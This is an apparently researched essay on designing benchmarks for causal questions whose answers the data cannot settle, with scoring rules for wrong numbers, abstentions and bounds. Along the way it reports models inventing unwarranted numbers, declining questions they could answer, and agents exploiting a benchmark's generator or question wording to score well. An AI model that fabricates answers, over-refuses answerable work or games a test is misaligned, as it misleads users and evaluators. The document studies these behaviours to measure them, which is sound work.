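Two 2026 benchmarks give opposite labels to similar causal structures. An instrument identifies the effect of treatment in the presence of a hidden confounder in Jung and colleagues' CausalIDView, but not in *CausalDS*. Both labels are right, because Jung and colleagues designed their simulations so that the confounder shifts outcomes without changing anyone's response to treatment. In those simulations, treatment has the same effect on everyone with the same recorded characteristics, so its effect on the people whose treatment the instrument changes is also its effect on everyone like them.

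The benchmarks also differ on whether two noisy measurements of a hidden confounder, like those from the rain gauge and the satellite, are enough to identify the effect. Jung and colleagues treat them as enough because their benchmark allows the further assumptions that *CausalDS* doesn't.

A graph can also omit facts that the story or the table supplies. In the irrigation example with numbers, the data identify the average effect on irrigated fields only because no field without the subsidy gets irrigated. Software given only the graph would report this effect as unidentified, because the graph allows farmers to irrigate without a subsidy. Authors should therefore compute bounds from the table where they can.

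### Matched pairs

Even with correct labels, a model may be able to score well on unidentified questions by responding to their wording. The irrigation story calls the subsoil property "unobserved" and "latent", and a model could decline whenever it sees such words. *Matched pairs*, which are two near-identical questions, only one of which has an identified target, prevent this.

In World C, for example, both versions use the same story about the drug, the hidden trait and blood pressure, and ask for the average treatment effect. In one version, the data include treatment, recovery and blood pressure, and the answer is 0.20. In the other, the day of the week on which each patient was born replaces blood pressure, and the answer is "not identifiable". Replacing the column instead of deleting it keeps the number of columns from revealing the answer. A model that responds only to the tone of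 the story will answer both versions the same way and get at most one right.

Some swaps should leave whether the target is identified unchanged. Otherwise, a model could learn that an extra medical measurement always means the target is identified. An author can also include identified questions that look unanswerable. For example, if the outcome was measured before treatment began, the treatment's effect on it is zero, however much hidden confounding there is. Jung and colleagues use this fact to test estimators on real trials, in one case asking for the effect of HIV drugs on immune cell counts taken before patients started the drugs.

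An author can also create a pair by keeping the data and changing the question. The voucher data and monotonicity identify the effect on pupils tutored only if they win, but not the effect on all pupils. Or the author can add one sentence that makes an unidentified target identified, such as "Tutoring raises every pupil's score by the same amount".

### One simulated world, several views

CausalIDView applies the hide-or-reveal idea to statistical estimators. Jung and colleagues simulate a complete population, including a confounder, a variable through which the treatment works, a randomized instrument and a pair of noisy measurements of the confounder. Every estimator receives the treatment, the outcome and some background characteristics. Four views each add one of the other four sources of information, and a fifth adds none. All five views use the same people, outcomes and true effects,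 so a difference in error between views can't come from a different population.

The researchers tested three *causal foundation models*, which are pretrained to estimate effects from a new data set without further training. They compared these models with methods that combine TabPFN, a general-purpose predictor for tables, with an explicit formula for each view. Across 40 simulated worlds, the TabPFN methods had the lowest error in three of the four identified views, while CausalFM, one of the causal foundation models, did best in the view with the instrument. Hiding a confounder sharply increased most models' errors.

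The researchers also changed the simulated world. Reversing the confounder's influence on outcomes does not change the treatment effect, but it changed the estimates from one model, CausalPFN. Doubling the influence of the variable through which the treatment works doubles the effect, but the estimates from another model, Do-PFN, did not track that change.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to these two models, because they received the instrument and the noisy measurements as ordinary columns, without being told what role each column played. None of the systems was a language model, and the main comparison asked only for estimates, so the study doesn't show whether a system would notice that the data can't determine a number. But its design would suit a test of abstention. Each pair of questions could use the view with no extra information for the unidentified version and any other view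 for the identified one, provided the questions stated the assumptions built into the simulation.

### Earlier datasets of unanswerable questions

Disguising unanswerable questions is an older idea. SQuAD 2.0, a 2018 reading test for language models, added more than 50,000 unanswerable questions to about 100,000 answerable ones. Crowdworkers wrote the unanswerable questions to look answerable, and each passage contained a plausible wrong answer, so models couldn't pass just by picking the most likely phrase. But "unanswerable" meant only that the passage didn't contain the answer, even if another text did. The label also relied on human judgment.

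Datasets of unanswerable mathematics problems came closer to proof. UMWP, from 2024, has 5,200 word problems, many of them made unanswerable by changing an answerable problem, for example by removing a quantity it needs. The rank condition can often confirm that the changed problem is unanswerable. Other problems are unanswerable because they contradict themselves. If a child with three apples gives away five, no situation fits the description, whereas at least two situations fit an unidentified problem. An author should label these two faults separately, because "there isn't enough information" is the wrong response to a contradiction.

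### How many to include, and what to tell the test-taker

The number of unidentified questions determines how precisely a benchmark can measure the rate of missed abstention. If the true rate is near 50%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 unidentified questions, and to within 5 points about 400. Each exam in *CausalDS* has fewer than 100. Asking the same question several times shows how consistent a model is, but it can't replace new questions.

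Variety among the unidentified questions also matters, and the hard exam has a better mix than the realistic one, which draws nearly all of its unidentified questions from instrument stories. The share of unidentified questions matters less if the benchmark reports missed and false abstentions separately, but it can change the ranking when a single score combines them.

An author must also decide whether the instructions should mention abstention. Telling the model that it may answer "not identifiable" is fair, but also gives it a hint that some questions have no answer. Leaving this out is closer to ordinary use, where people seldom invite a refusal, but the grader then has to recognize a refusal in the model's own words.

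The best approach is to run the same questions with and without an invitation to abstain, since the difference in results shows how much a model depends on the invitation. Within each run, every question should carry the same instructions. If only the unidentified questions mentioned abstention, a model could pass by abstaining whenever the instructions mentioned it.

### Targets that are almost unidentified

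Some targets are identified in principle, but no feasible sample can estimate them well. Suppose that in the voucher question, tutoring raises every pupil's score by the same amount, half of 10,000 pupils win vouchers, and scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the difference in mean scores between winners and other pupils is 2 × 20 / √10,000 = 0.4 points. Since the voucher raises the tutoring rate by 40 percentage points, the standard error of the estimated effect of tutoring is about 0.4 / 0.40 = 1 point.

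If the voucher raised the tutoring rate by only 1 percentage point, it would be a *weak instrument*. The standard error would be about 0.4 / 0.01 = 40 points, which is useless on a 100-point scale, and bringing it back to 1 point would take 16 million pupils. Even these figures are optimistic, because the usual standard error formula is unreliable when the instrument is weak. The correct answer is that the effect is identified, along with an interval that shows how imprecise the estimate from this sample is. "Not identifiable" would be wrong, and a number without an interval would be misleading.

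A task on the realistic exam in *CausalDS* has a similar problem without an instrument. The confounder determines treatment so sharply that everyone in the lowest half of its range is treated and no one in the highest tenth is. According to the graph, adjustment identifies the effect, which is 0.42. But the data contain almost no comparable treated and untreated people over most of the range, so the estimate depends on which curve the analyst uses to fill the gap. Leban and colleagues tried several adjustments and got estimates from 0.11 to 0.82. Claude Opus 4.8 answered about 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 in its three runs. The answer key would count an abstention as wrong, although caution is justified.

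A quantity can also be unidentified but still known to within a narrow range. If 99% of voucher winners got tutored and only 1% of other pupils did, the average effect over all pupils would still be unidentified without further assumptions. But its bounds would be only 2 points apart, so their midpoint would be off by at most 1 point. A model that refused to give a number would be correct that the data don't determine the effect, but it would withhold a useful estimate.

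An author can set two thresholds to keep borderline questions from blurring the results. A question counts as identified only if a competent reference analysis of the supplied data usually falls within the grader's tolerance. It counts as unidentified only if the bounds on the answer are several times wider than that tolerance. Questions that meet neither condition are useful for testing how well a model states its uncertainty, but they should form a separate group with interval answers.

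## Setting the penalty for a wrong number and the credit for declining

Once a benchmark has questions with reliable labels, its author has to decide how many points each response earns. A model can raise its score by inventing numbers if wrong answers carry no penalty, or by declining questions it would probably have answered correctly if the penalty is too large.

### The break-even probability

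The usual solution, which predates language models, is to give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention, and to deduct L points for a wrong answer, where L is the *error penalty*. An answer with probability p of being correct then earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is higher than the score for abstaining only if p is greater than L/(1 + L).

Kalai and colleagues cite a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow as a classic source for this approach. Chow considered a machine that may reject an unclear pattern instead of classifying it. The best rule is to reject whenever the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold, which depends on how heavily errors are penalized compared with rejections.

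Exams can use the same principle. On a multiple-choice question with five options, a penalty of 1/4 point for each wrong answer makes a blind guess worth 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0 points on average. A student who can rule out one option gains an average of about 0.06 points by guessing (0.25 − 0.75 × 0.25).

The table shows the break-even probability for four penalties. The last two columns show the scores, in points per 100 questions, that GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, the two older models compared earlier, would get for their SimpleQA answers under each penalty.

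| Penalty L | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| 1 | 50% | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −46.4 | −209.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −171.2 | −670.6 |

Nobody told the models about a penalty, and they might have declined more often if someone had. But o4-mini leads only when the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.08, the point at which the two models tie.

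The choice of L is somewhat arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of an elevator. In its published guidelines for its models, OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't say by how much. A common choice is L = 1, as in the "net score" that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.6. This sets the threshold at 50%, but there is no reason to think that is right for every use.

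However, L = 0 is also a choice, and it is harder to defend than most because it treats a false elevator capacity as no worse than an admission of ignorance. An author can also work out the penalty at which two models swap ranks. If they swap at 0.08, penalties of 1 and 3 give the same ranking, but if they swap at 2, the rankings differ and the author should report both results.

A grader can describe the same rule as a reward for abstaining. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and an abstention earns t = L/(1 + L). Subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, −L and 0 again, so the best strategy and the ranking of models stay the same. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because it is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, you should answer only when you are more than 75% sure. But a model that declines everything scores 0.75 instead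 of 0, which could mislead a reader who doesn't know the rule.

### When "not identifiable" is a correct answer

A penalty alone doesn't stop models from inventing answers to unidentified questions. In the two-world question about the hospital, the benchmark's generator picked the world with no effect 60% of the time. With a penalty of L = 1, answering "0" scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, which is more than declining scores. Declining scores higher only when L is above 1.5. If the generator picked that world 95% of the time, L would have to be above 19, and a model would then have to be more than 95% sure before answering any question, including the identified ones.

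The answer key therefore has to change before the penalty does. For an unidentified target, no number should count as correct, and "not identifiable" should earn 1 point.

Now the model must weigh two possible answers. Let q be its probability that the target is unidentified, and r its chance of giving a correct number if the target is identified. A number is correct with probability (1 − q)r, so it earns (1 + L)(1 − q)r − L on average. "Not identifiable" is correct with probability q. If a wrong "not identifiable" costs nothing, it earns q on average. Giving a number is therefore better when

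(1 + L)(1 − q)r − L > q.

Solving for q gives a cut-off of ((1 + L)r − L) / ((1 + L)r + 1). The model should give a number only if its probability that the target is unidentified is below this value:

| Penalty L | Cut-off for q if r = 0.9 | Cut-off for q if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.13 | never give a number |
| 9 | never give a number | never give a number |

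Suppose a model thinks there is a 35% chance that the average effect of irrigation is unidentified, and r is 0.9. A number would be correct with probability 0.65 × 0.9 = 0.585. With no penalty, giving a number scores 0.585 on average and answering "not identifiable" scores 0.35, so the model should give the number. With a penalty of L = 1, giving a number scores 0.17 on average, so the model should decline.

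If a model thinks the target is probably unidentified, it should decline even with no penalty, because the credit for "not identifiable" is enough. The penalty changes the decision only when the model has moderate doubts. It has little effect on a model with almost no doubt, like Gemma 4 26B, which treated the irrigation subsidy as enough to identify the target. With q = 0.02 and r = 0.9, a model would be 88% confident in its number, and L would have to exceed about 7.3 for declining to score better. At that penalty, the model would also decline every identified question on which it was equally confident.

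These calculations assume a test-taker that knows the scoring rule and tries to maximize its score. A model may not behave this way, especially if its training rewarded it for always giving a number.

### "I don't know" and "no one could know from this"

The right-hand column of the table shows a flaw in this rule. Suppose a model is 98% sure that an effect is identified, but has only a 60% chance of calculating it correctly. With L = 3, a number earns −0.65 points on average, while "not identifiable" earns 0.02. The best response is therefore "not identifiable", which the model is 98% sure is false.

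The model needs to be able to answer "I don't know", which describes its own knowledge, as well as "not identifiable", which describes the question. In the front-door example, where the drug works by normalizing blood pressure, the data determine the drug's effect, so "not identifiable" would be false. But a model that has never learned the front-door method can truthfully answer "I don't know".

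Using the same code for "I can't work out the answer" and "the data can't settle this question" causes scoring problems. If declining earns a full point on unidentified questions, a model that is merely stuck gets as much credit as one that recognizes why the data can't settle the question. If declining loses points on identified questions, a model that admits it is stuck gets the same score as one that wrongly claims the data can't settle the question. The results also don't show whether the model needs to learn more methods or get better at judging identification.

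A fairer rule uses separate codes and applies the penalty to both kinds of wrong claim:

| Response | Target is identified | Target is unidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 if correct, −L if wrong | −L |
| "Not identifiable" | −L | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

The best strategy is now simple. The model compares its chance of being right with a number, (1 − q)r, and its chance of being right with "not identifiable", q. It picks the more likely answer if that chance is above L/(1 + L), and otherwise says "I don't know". For r = 0.9, this gives:

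| Penalty L | Give a number if q is below | Say "not identifiable" if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 9 | never | 0.90 |

"I don't know" is the best answer when a model's confidence falls between the two cut-offs. With no penalty, there is no gap between them, so declining never improves the model's expected score. At L = 3 the gap is wide, and "I don't know" becomes the best answer even for the model that was 98% sure the effect was identified.

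The two penalties don't have to be equal. An unnecessary "not identifiable" may do less harm than an invented treatment effect, because the user can ask someone else. An author who believes this can set a smaller penalty for the unnecessary "not identifiable", as long as it is large enough that a model can't improve its score by using the phrase to avoid answerable questions.

Some benchmarks already give models one of these two ways out. The testing company Artificial Analysis sets AI agents realistic office projects in its AA-Briefcase benchmark. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, agents can abandon a task if they conclude that it is impossible, for instance because a required input is missing, but they are told not to do so just to "escape difficulty". An agent that finds a possible task too hard therefore has no honest way to say so. In GDPval-AA, another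 of the company's benchmarks, an agent can abandon a task if it doesn't believe that it can complete it, so an abandoned task could be either impossible or just too hard for the agent.

Hedged answers need a rule as well. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting responses into correct, wrong and abstaining leaves no place for "I would guess 0.30". The simplest solution is to require exactly one code per response and grade any number as an answer, even if it is hedged. Otherwise, a model that writes "probably 0.30, though it may not be identifiable" could get credit whether the right response was 0.30 or declining to answer.

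### Telling the test-taker the rules

A model can't adjust to a penalty that it doesn't know about. Kalai and colleagues call a question an *open rubric* if it tells the test-taker how errors and abstentions count. For the rule above with L = 3, the instructions might read:

"A correct number earns 1 point, and so does a correct 'not identifiable'. 'I don't know' earns 0. Any other response loses 3 points, so choose 'I don't know' unless you are more than 75% sure of another answer."

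The last clause saves the model from having to derive the threshold, which isn't what the benchmark is meant to test.

In February 2026, the researchers tested open rubrics on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, which they described to the models as credit for abstaining. To see which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt the consistency check mentioned earlier, they ran each model with and without the check, which makes a model abstain when its two answers disagree.

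The table gives average scores per question, first without the check and then with it:

| Model | Rules not stated, L = 0 | Rules not stated, L = 1 | Rules stated, L = 0 | Rules stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
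| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. The difference between the first two columns is the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, the check reduced that share from 44% to 14% but also lowered accuracy by 7 points.

With the rules stated, the check improved every model's score at all four penalties. At L = 0, though, abstaining is pointless because wrong answers carry no penalty, so the researchers used a different version of the check in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The gain of 1 or 2 points there comes from having a second try rather than from abstaining.

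The second column also shows that a penalty favors the check even if the models don't know about the penalty. Stating the rules also lets the models adjust their behavior. At L = 1, stating the rules raised GPT-5's score without the check from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. At L = 0, it raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 37% to 46%, because the instructions told it to guess. Opus had been declining about a third of the questions, so its ordinary accuracy understated how many it could get right.

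The models adjusted too little. In all but one case, they abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at L = 3 and L = 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at L = 3 means that a model was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it answered, and 75% is the accuracy needed to break even under that rule.

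A consistency check would probably help less with unidentified quantities, because it catches guesses that change from one attempt to the next, such as an invented date. A model that always assumes irrigation affects every field equally would give the same answer each time and pass the check. In *CausalDS*, seven of the twelve models gave the same wrong verdict on the irrigation story in all three runs.

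### Refusals, stakes and obedience

Encouraging a model to guess can add many more wrong answers than right ones, which matters to a developer who may worry that users dislike refusals and will switch to a model that always answers. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to guess if unsure on SimpleQA, it answered 98.5% of the questions instead of 36.8%. Only about 9% of the additional answers were right, compared with 43% of those it had originally chosen to give. The guesses were therefore worth having only if someone would accept nearly ten more wrong answers to get one more right one.

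Some people would accept that, such as someone trying to remember a film title they would recognize on sight. The scoring rule doesn't favor refusals in general. With L = 1, a model that declines when it is 80% sure gives up 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average, so a model that declines too readily will score lower than one with the same knowledge and better judgment.

The film title and the elevator need different thresholds. Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the paper, says in a talk also called *Why language models hallucinate* that the penalty should depend on the confidence the situation requires. A benchmark author can therefore ask the same questions under several stated penalties and report a score for each. Comparing the scores shows whether a model can become more cautious when the stakes rise.

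Stated rules do have a drawback, which is that they test obedience as well as self-knowledge. A model might score badly because it ignores the instructions or because it can't tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Looking at the answers it drops helps separate these explanations. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions at L = 1 and gets 48 right. Here is what it might do when told that L is 3:

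| What the model does at L = 3 | Answers | Right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the new rule | 80 | 48 | −48 |
| Drops 30 answers at random | 50 | 30 | −30 |
| Drops mostly wrong answers | 50 | 40 | 10 |

The model in the second row follows the instruction to be more careful but can't tell which questions it is likely to get wrong, so its answers are right 60% of the time both before and after. Only the third model shows this ability, because its accuracy on the questions it still answers rises to 80%. An author should therefore publish the number of answers and the share that are right at each penalty, along with the score.

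Kalai and colleagues point out that real users also rarely say how sure they want a model to be. A model might behave well when the instructions describe a penalty but invent numbers when they don't. To catch this, a benchmark's author should also run the questions without the scoring rules and apply a penalty that suits the setting, such as a high one for questions about medical treatment. A low score in that run is harder to interpret, because the model may have judged the stakes differently from the author, but reasonably.

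### AA-Omniscience

The experiment with open rubrics was a one-time study, but at least one regularly updated leaderboard now penalizes errors. Declan Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis introduced its test of factual knowledge in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). An AI agent wrote the original 6,000 questions from authoritative sources, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and an abstention earns 0, so L = 1. The net score runs from −100 to 100.

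In its launch announcement for *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis defends the penalty by arguing that a model should never make up facts, whereas attempting a new software feature can be useful even if it might not work. Only three models scored above zero at launch, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

Scores have risen a lot since then. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions and leaves out questions that had become too easy. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

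The page also reports a *hallucination rate*, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that aren't fully correct (wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions). This sense of hallucination is narrower than the one used for unidentified quantities, where a number can be unwarranted even if it turns out to be right.

A model can lead on accuracy and still have a high hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on version 1.1, at 68%. Since its net score is 46, it must have answered about 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions wrong. Out of every 100 questions, it therefore answered about 22 of the 32 it didn't get right with a wrong answer, which is a hallucination rate of 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% and its net score imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly.

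The next table applies other penalties to the same answers. The figures come from rounded percentages, so those in the last column could be off by up to about ten points.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 59 | 54 | 45 | 18 |

Fable gives more of the right answers, so it would be the better choice for someone who can easily check each answer. Carbon scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about half the credit for a right one.

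Sometimes two models swap ranks at exactly the penalty the benchmark uses. In September, Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the original questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5, but its hallucination rate was 72.6%, compared with 63.6% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Fable 5.1 therefore gave wrong answers to about 23.8% of the questions and Fable 5 to about 22.0%, so with the benchmark's penalty of 1, both had a net score of about 43.4. Fable 5.1 ranks higher at any penalty below 1 and lower at any penalty above 1.

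A model can hallucinate less without becoming less accurate. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points.

A low hallucination rate alone is little evidence that a model is useful, because any model can get a rate of zero by declining every question. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page for the original version of the benchmark was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

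The rate can also get worse when a model improves. Artificial Analysis includes the benchmark in its Intelligence Index, an overall ranking of models, where accuracy counts for 10 points out of 100 and one minus the hallucination rate for 5. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and 15 wrong, and declines 5. Its hallucination rate is 15/20 = 75%, so it earns 8 + 1.25 = 9.25 points. If it learns the answers to the five questions it declined, it has 85 right and 15 wrong, so its hallucination rate rises to 100% and it earns only 8.5 points. Its net score rises from 65 to 70. An author who wants to report errors separately should report wrong answers as a share of all questions, or of all questions whose targets are unidentified, so that learning a fact can't make the figure worse.

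AA-Omniscience asks only questions that have known answers, so a model could score 100 by answering every question correctly and never declining. The benchmark tests whether models decline when they should, but not whether they can identify questions that nobody could answer.

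## Scoring bounds and intervals

"Not identifiable" is a correct answer to the hospital question, but it leaves out that the table limits the average treatment effect to between −0.35 and 0.65.

Knowing the bounds can change what the hospital does. Under minimax regret, the decision rule described earlier, it would treat 50% of its patients if it knew only that the effect was between −1 and 1, and 65% once it knew the bounds. Maringgele makes a similar point, that even wide bounds show policymakers the best and worst cases that fit the data.

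### Why CausalDS gives no credit for bounds

*CausalDS* counts bounds on an unidentified effect as a missed abstention, so correct bounds score zero, the same as an invented number. Leban and colleagues call this policy deliberate. They argue that the measure used for identified targets, an answer's distance from the simulated effect, would be meaningless when the data don't determine the effect.

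They are right about that measure, but a grader could instead compare the submitted bounds with bounds computed from the data. This would help little on the 59% of tasks on each exam that have a continuous outcome, because their bounds are often infinite, which makes "not identifiable" a nearly complete answer. For the other 41%, which have yes-or-no outcomes, the policy discards useful answers.

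### The interval score

Statisticians have a standard way to grade ranges, the *interval score*. Robert Winkler introduced it in 1972, and Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery analyzed it in a widely cited 2007 paper. Suppose a forecaster gives an interval that should contain the truth with probability 1 − α. Then

score = width + (2/α) × (distance by which the interval misses the truth).

The distance is zero if the truth is inside the interval, and lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so a miss adds 40 points to the score per unit of distance.

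In the hospital example, the effect is 0.30 in world A and 0 in world B. The bounds, −0.35 to 0.65, contain both values and are 1 wide, so they score 1.00 in either world. An agent that believes it is in world A might answer "0.25 to 0.35". That answer scores 0.10 in world A, but in world B it misses by 0.25 and scores 0.10 + 40 × 0.25 = 10.10. If p is the probability of world A, its average score is 0.10 + 10(1 − p), which is better than 1.00 only if p is above 0.91. The score discourages false precision much more strongly than a grader that marks numbers right or wrong.

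With the factor 2/α, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the interval they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster raises the lower end of a 95% interval by 0.01. The narrower width reduces the penalty by 0.01, but if the truth is below the interval, the miss adds another 0.40. The change improves the expected score only if the forecaster thinks the chance that the truth is below the interval is less than 0.01/0.40 = 2.5%. The same holds at the upper end, so the best interval leaves a 2.5% chance on each side.

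### Why the correct bounds lose

Suppose an agent has learned that the benchmark uses only worlds A and B. It can answer "0 to 0.30", which contains both possible effects and always scores 0.30. The agent then beats the correct bounds, which score 1.00, by using its knowledge of the generator. "0 to 0.30" is the best possible answer whenever each world has more than a 2.5% chance.

A more varied generator reduces the advantage but doesn't remove it. The effect in this example is 0.15 + 0.5(q − r), where q and r are the two recovery rates missing from the table. If the generator draws both uniformly from 0 to 1, the effect can take any value between −0.35 and 0.65, but values near the ends are rare. The best interval is then about −0.24 to 0.54, with an average score of 0.85. The correct bounds would be the best answer only if the generator picked each extreme value at least 2.5% of the time.

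The interval score is a proper scoring rule designed to elicit a forecaster's beliefs about where the truth is, so this is not a defect in the score. Bounds instead show which values the data allow.

Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, train a neural network on simulated worlds to take a data set and return a probability distribution over possible effects. However much data the network gets, the shape of that distribution can depend on how often each kind of world appeared in training, but its ends do not, provided that the training worlds include every kind that could have produced the data. Bellot and Dhir prove that the ends then approach the correct bounds as the data set grows, at least for variables with a limited number of possible values. They point out that earlier networks of this kind offer no such guarantee because their training worlds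 may leave out some possibilities, as in the extreme case of an agent that has seen only worlds A and B.

### Comparing the ends with the computed bounds

A grader can credit an agent for working out what the data allow by ignoring the simulated effect and comparing each end of the answer with the computed bound. The answer "0 to 0.30" is off by 0.35 at each end, so its total endpoint error is 0.70. The correct bounds have an error of 0, whichever world the generator picked.

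The plain total error is 1.00 both for "−1 to 1", which is true but uninformative, and for "0.30" alone, which is invented. Excluding values that the data allow is worse than including values that the data rule out, so it should be penalized more. The last column of the table triples the error for an end that is too far in, then rescales the result so that the correct bounds score 1 and "−1 to 1" scores 0.

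| Answer | Interval score, world A | Interval score, world B | Total endpoint error | Credit with triple charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.35 to 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| −0.50 to 0.80 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| −1 to 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0 to 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 | −1.10 |
| 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.10 | 10.10 | 0.90 | −1.70 |
| 0.30 alone | 0 | 12.00 | 1.00 | −2.00 |

Giving zero for an empty answer follows a suggestion in Greenberg's *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018), which describes the design of an app that trains people to make forecasts. Greenberg argues that a forecaster who expresses total uncertainty should get zero points, partly because this makes it easy to skip a question. Here, an agent that can't work out the bounds can answer "−1 to 1", meaning "I don't know", without losing points.

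With the penalty tripled, an unsure agent should place each end of its interval where it sees a 25% chance that the correct bound is farther out. This is the same trade-off as an error penalty of L = 3.

Endpoint scoring is the right choice when a question asks what the data and assumptions allow. It works only if the question states the assumptions, because they determine the bounds. If the question stated that the treatment harms no one and that the treated were in better shape to begin with, "0 to 0.30" would be exactly right.

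The interval score is the right choice when the target is identified and the only uncertainty comes from a limited sample. It also suits forecasts of real events, such as next year's inflation, because knowing what usually happens is part of the skill being tested.

If a benchmark mixes identified and unidentified questions, the answer form shouldn't reveal which is which. One solution is to request, for every question, the lowest and highest values consistent with the assumptions and with unlimited data of the kind supplied. For an identified target, these are the same number. A separate field can collect a 95% interval that allows for sampling error.

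### Loose bounds, and a loose answer key

An agent can also give bounds that are valid but wider than necessary. In the voucher example, where a lottery awards tutoring vouchers, the average effect of tutoring is between −10 and 50 points. Suppose an agent ignores the lottery and pools all the pupils, half of whom won vouchers. Tutored pupils then contribute 29 points to the overall average and untutored pupils contribute 22. The unseen scores could be anything from 0 to 100, so the average would be between 29 and 89 if everyone were tutored, and between 22 and 62 if no one were. The agent would therefore report an effect between −33 and 67 points.

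Molinari calls such a range an outer region and explains that it can still be useful. It is often much easier to compute, and it may settle the practical question, such as whether a policy does any harm. But a looser range gives weaker predictions and is less likely to reveal that an assumption is false, so partial credit seems right. On the scale above, with −100 to 100 as the empty answer, "−33 to 67" would earn 0.71. A benchmark can also ask separately whether the effect must be positive, and give full credit to any agent whose range is tight enough to answer correctly.

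A loose answer key is a more serious problem. If the benchmark's author had overlooked the lottery and used −33 to 67 as the key, an agent that answered "−10 to 50" would get a credit of −0.20 for seeming to exclude possible values, even though its answer was better than the key.

Bellot and Dhir define the tightest bounds as the smallest and largest values among all causal models that reproduce the data. An author can therefore check an answer key by finding such a model for each bound that attains it. The linear programs described earlier produce these models.

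### Sampling error in the bounds

Bounds computed from a sample are estimates. In the hospital example, the lower bound is −(0.15 + 0.20) = −0.35, the negative of the share of patients who either took the treatment and stayed ill or recovered without it. With 1,000 patients, the standard error of this bound is about 0.015. The upper bound is always 1 higher, so it has the same standard error.

How far should an agent extend the range to allow for this? Guido Imbens and Charles Manski showed in 2004 that the answer depends on what the interval is supposed to contain:

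- To contain the whole identified set 95% of the time, the interval must extend 1.96 standard errors beyond each estimated bound, which gives −0.380 to 0.680.
- To contain the true effect 95% of the time, 1.645 standard errors are enough, which gives −0.375 to 0.675.

When the bounds are far apart, the smaller margin is enough for the true effect because the effect can't be near both of them. If it is at the lower bound, only an error at the lower end can exclude it. When the bounds are very close together, an error at either end could exclude it, so the multiplier has to rise to 1.96. Imbens and Manski give a formula for the cases in between.

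The difference is negligible here, but question writers who want sampling error included should specify which of the two intervals they mean. It's often simpler to tell the agent to treat the percentages in the table as exact, so that the answer key doesn't have to account for sampling error.

Bellot and Dhir's experiments show how the two kinds of uncertainty can be told apart as data accumulate. They tested their network and an older sampling method on simulated data with two yes-or-no variables. With 10 observations, the average range was 0.70 wide for the network and 0.92 for the older method. With 400 observations, both averaged 0.63. Coverage, the share of cases in which the range contains what it should, was 99% or 100% throughout. A grader that checked only coverage would have rated the methods as equal, even though the network's ranges were narrower, and so more informative, on small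 samples.

### Models' intervals are too narrow

When models do give intervals, the intervals are usually too narrow. Leban and colleagues examined 2,231 intervals that the twelve models gave for identified effects in *CausalDS*. The intervals should have contained the true effect 95% of the time, but only 39% did. Coverage was 79% when the data recorded every variable directly, and fell to 29% with the noisiest measurements.

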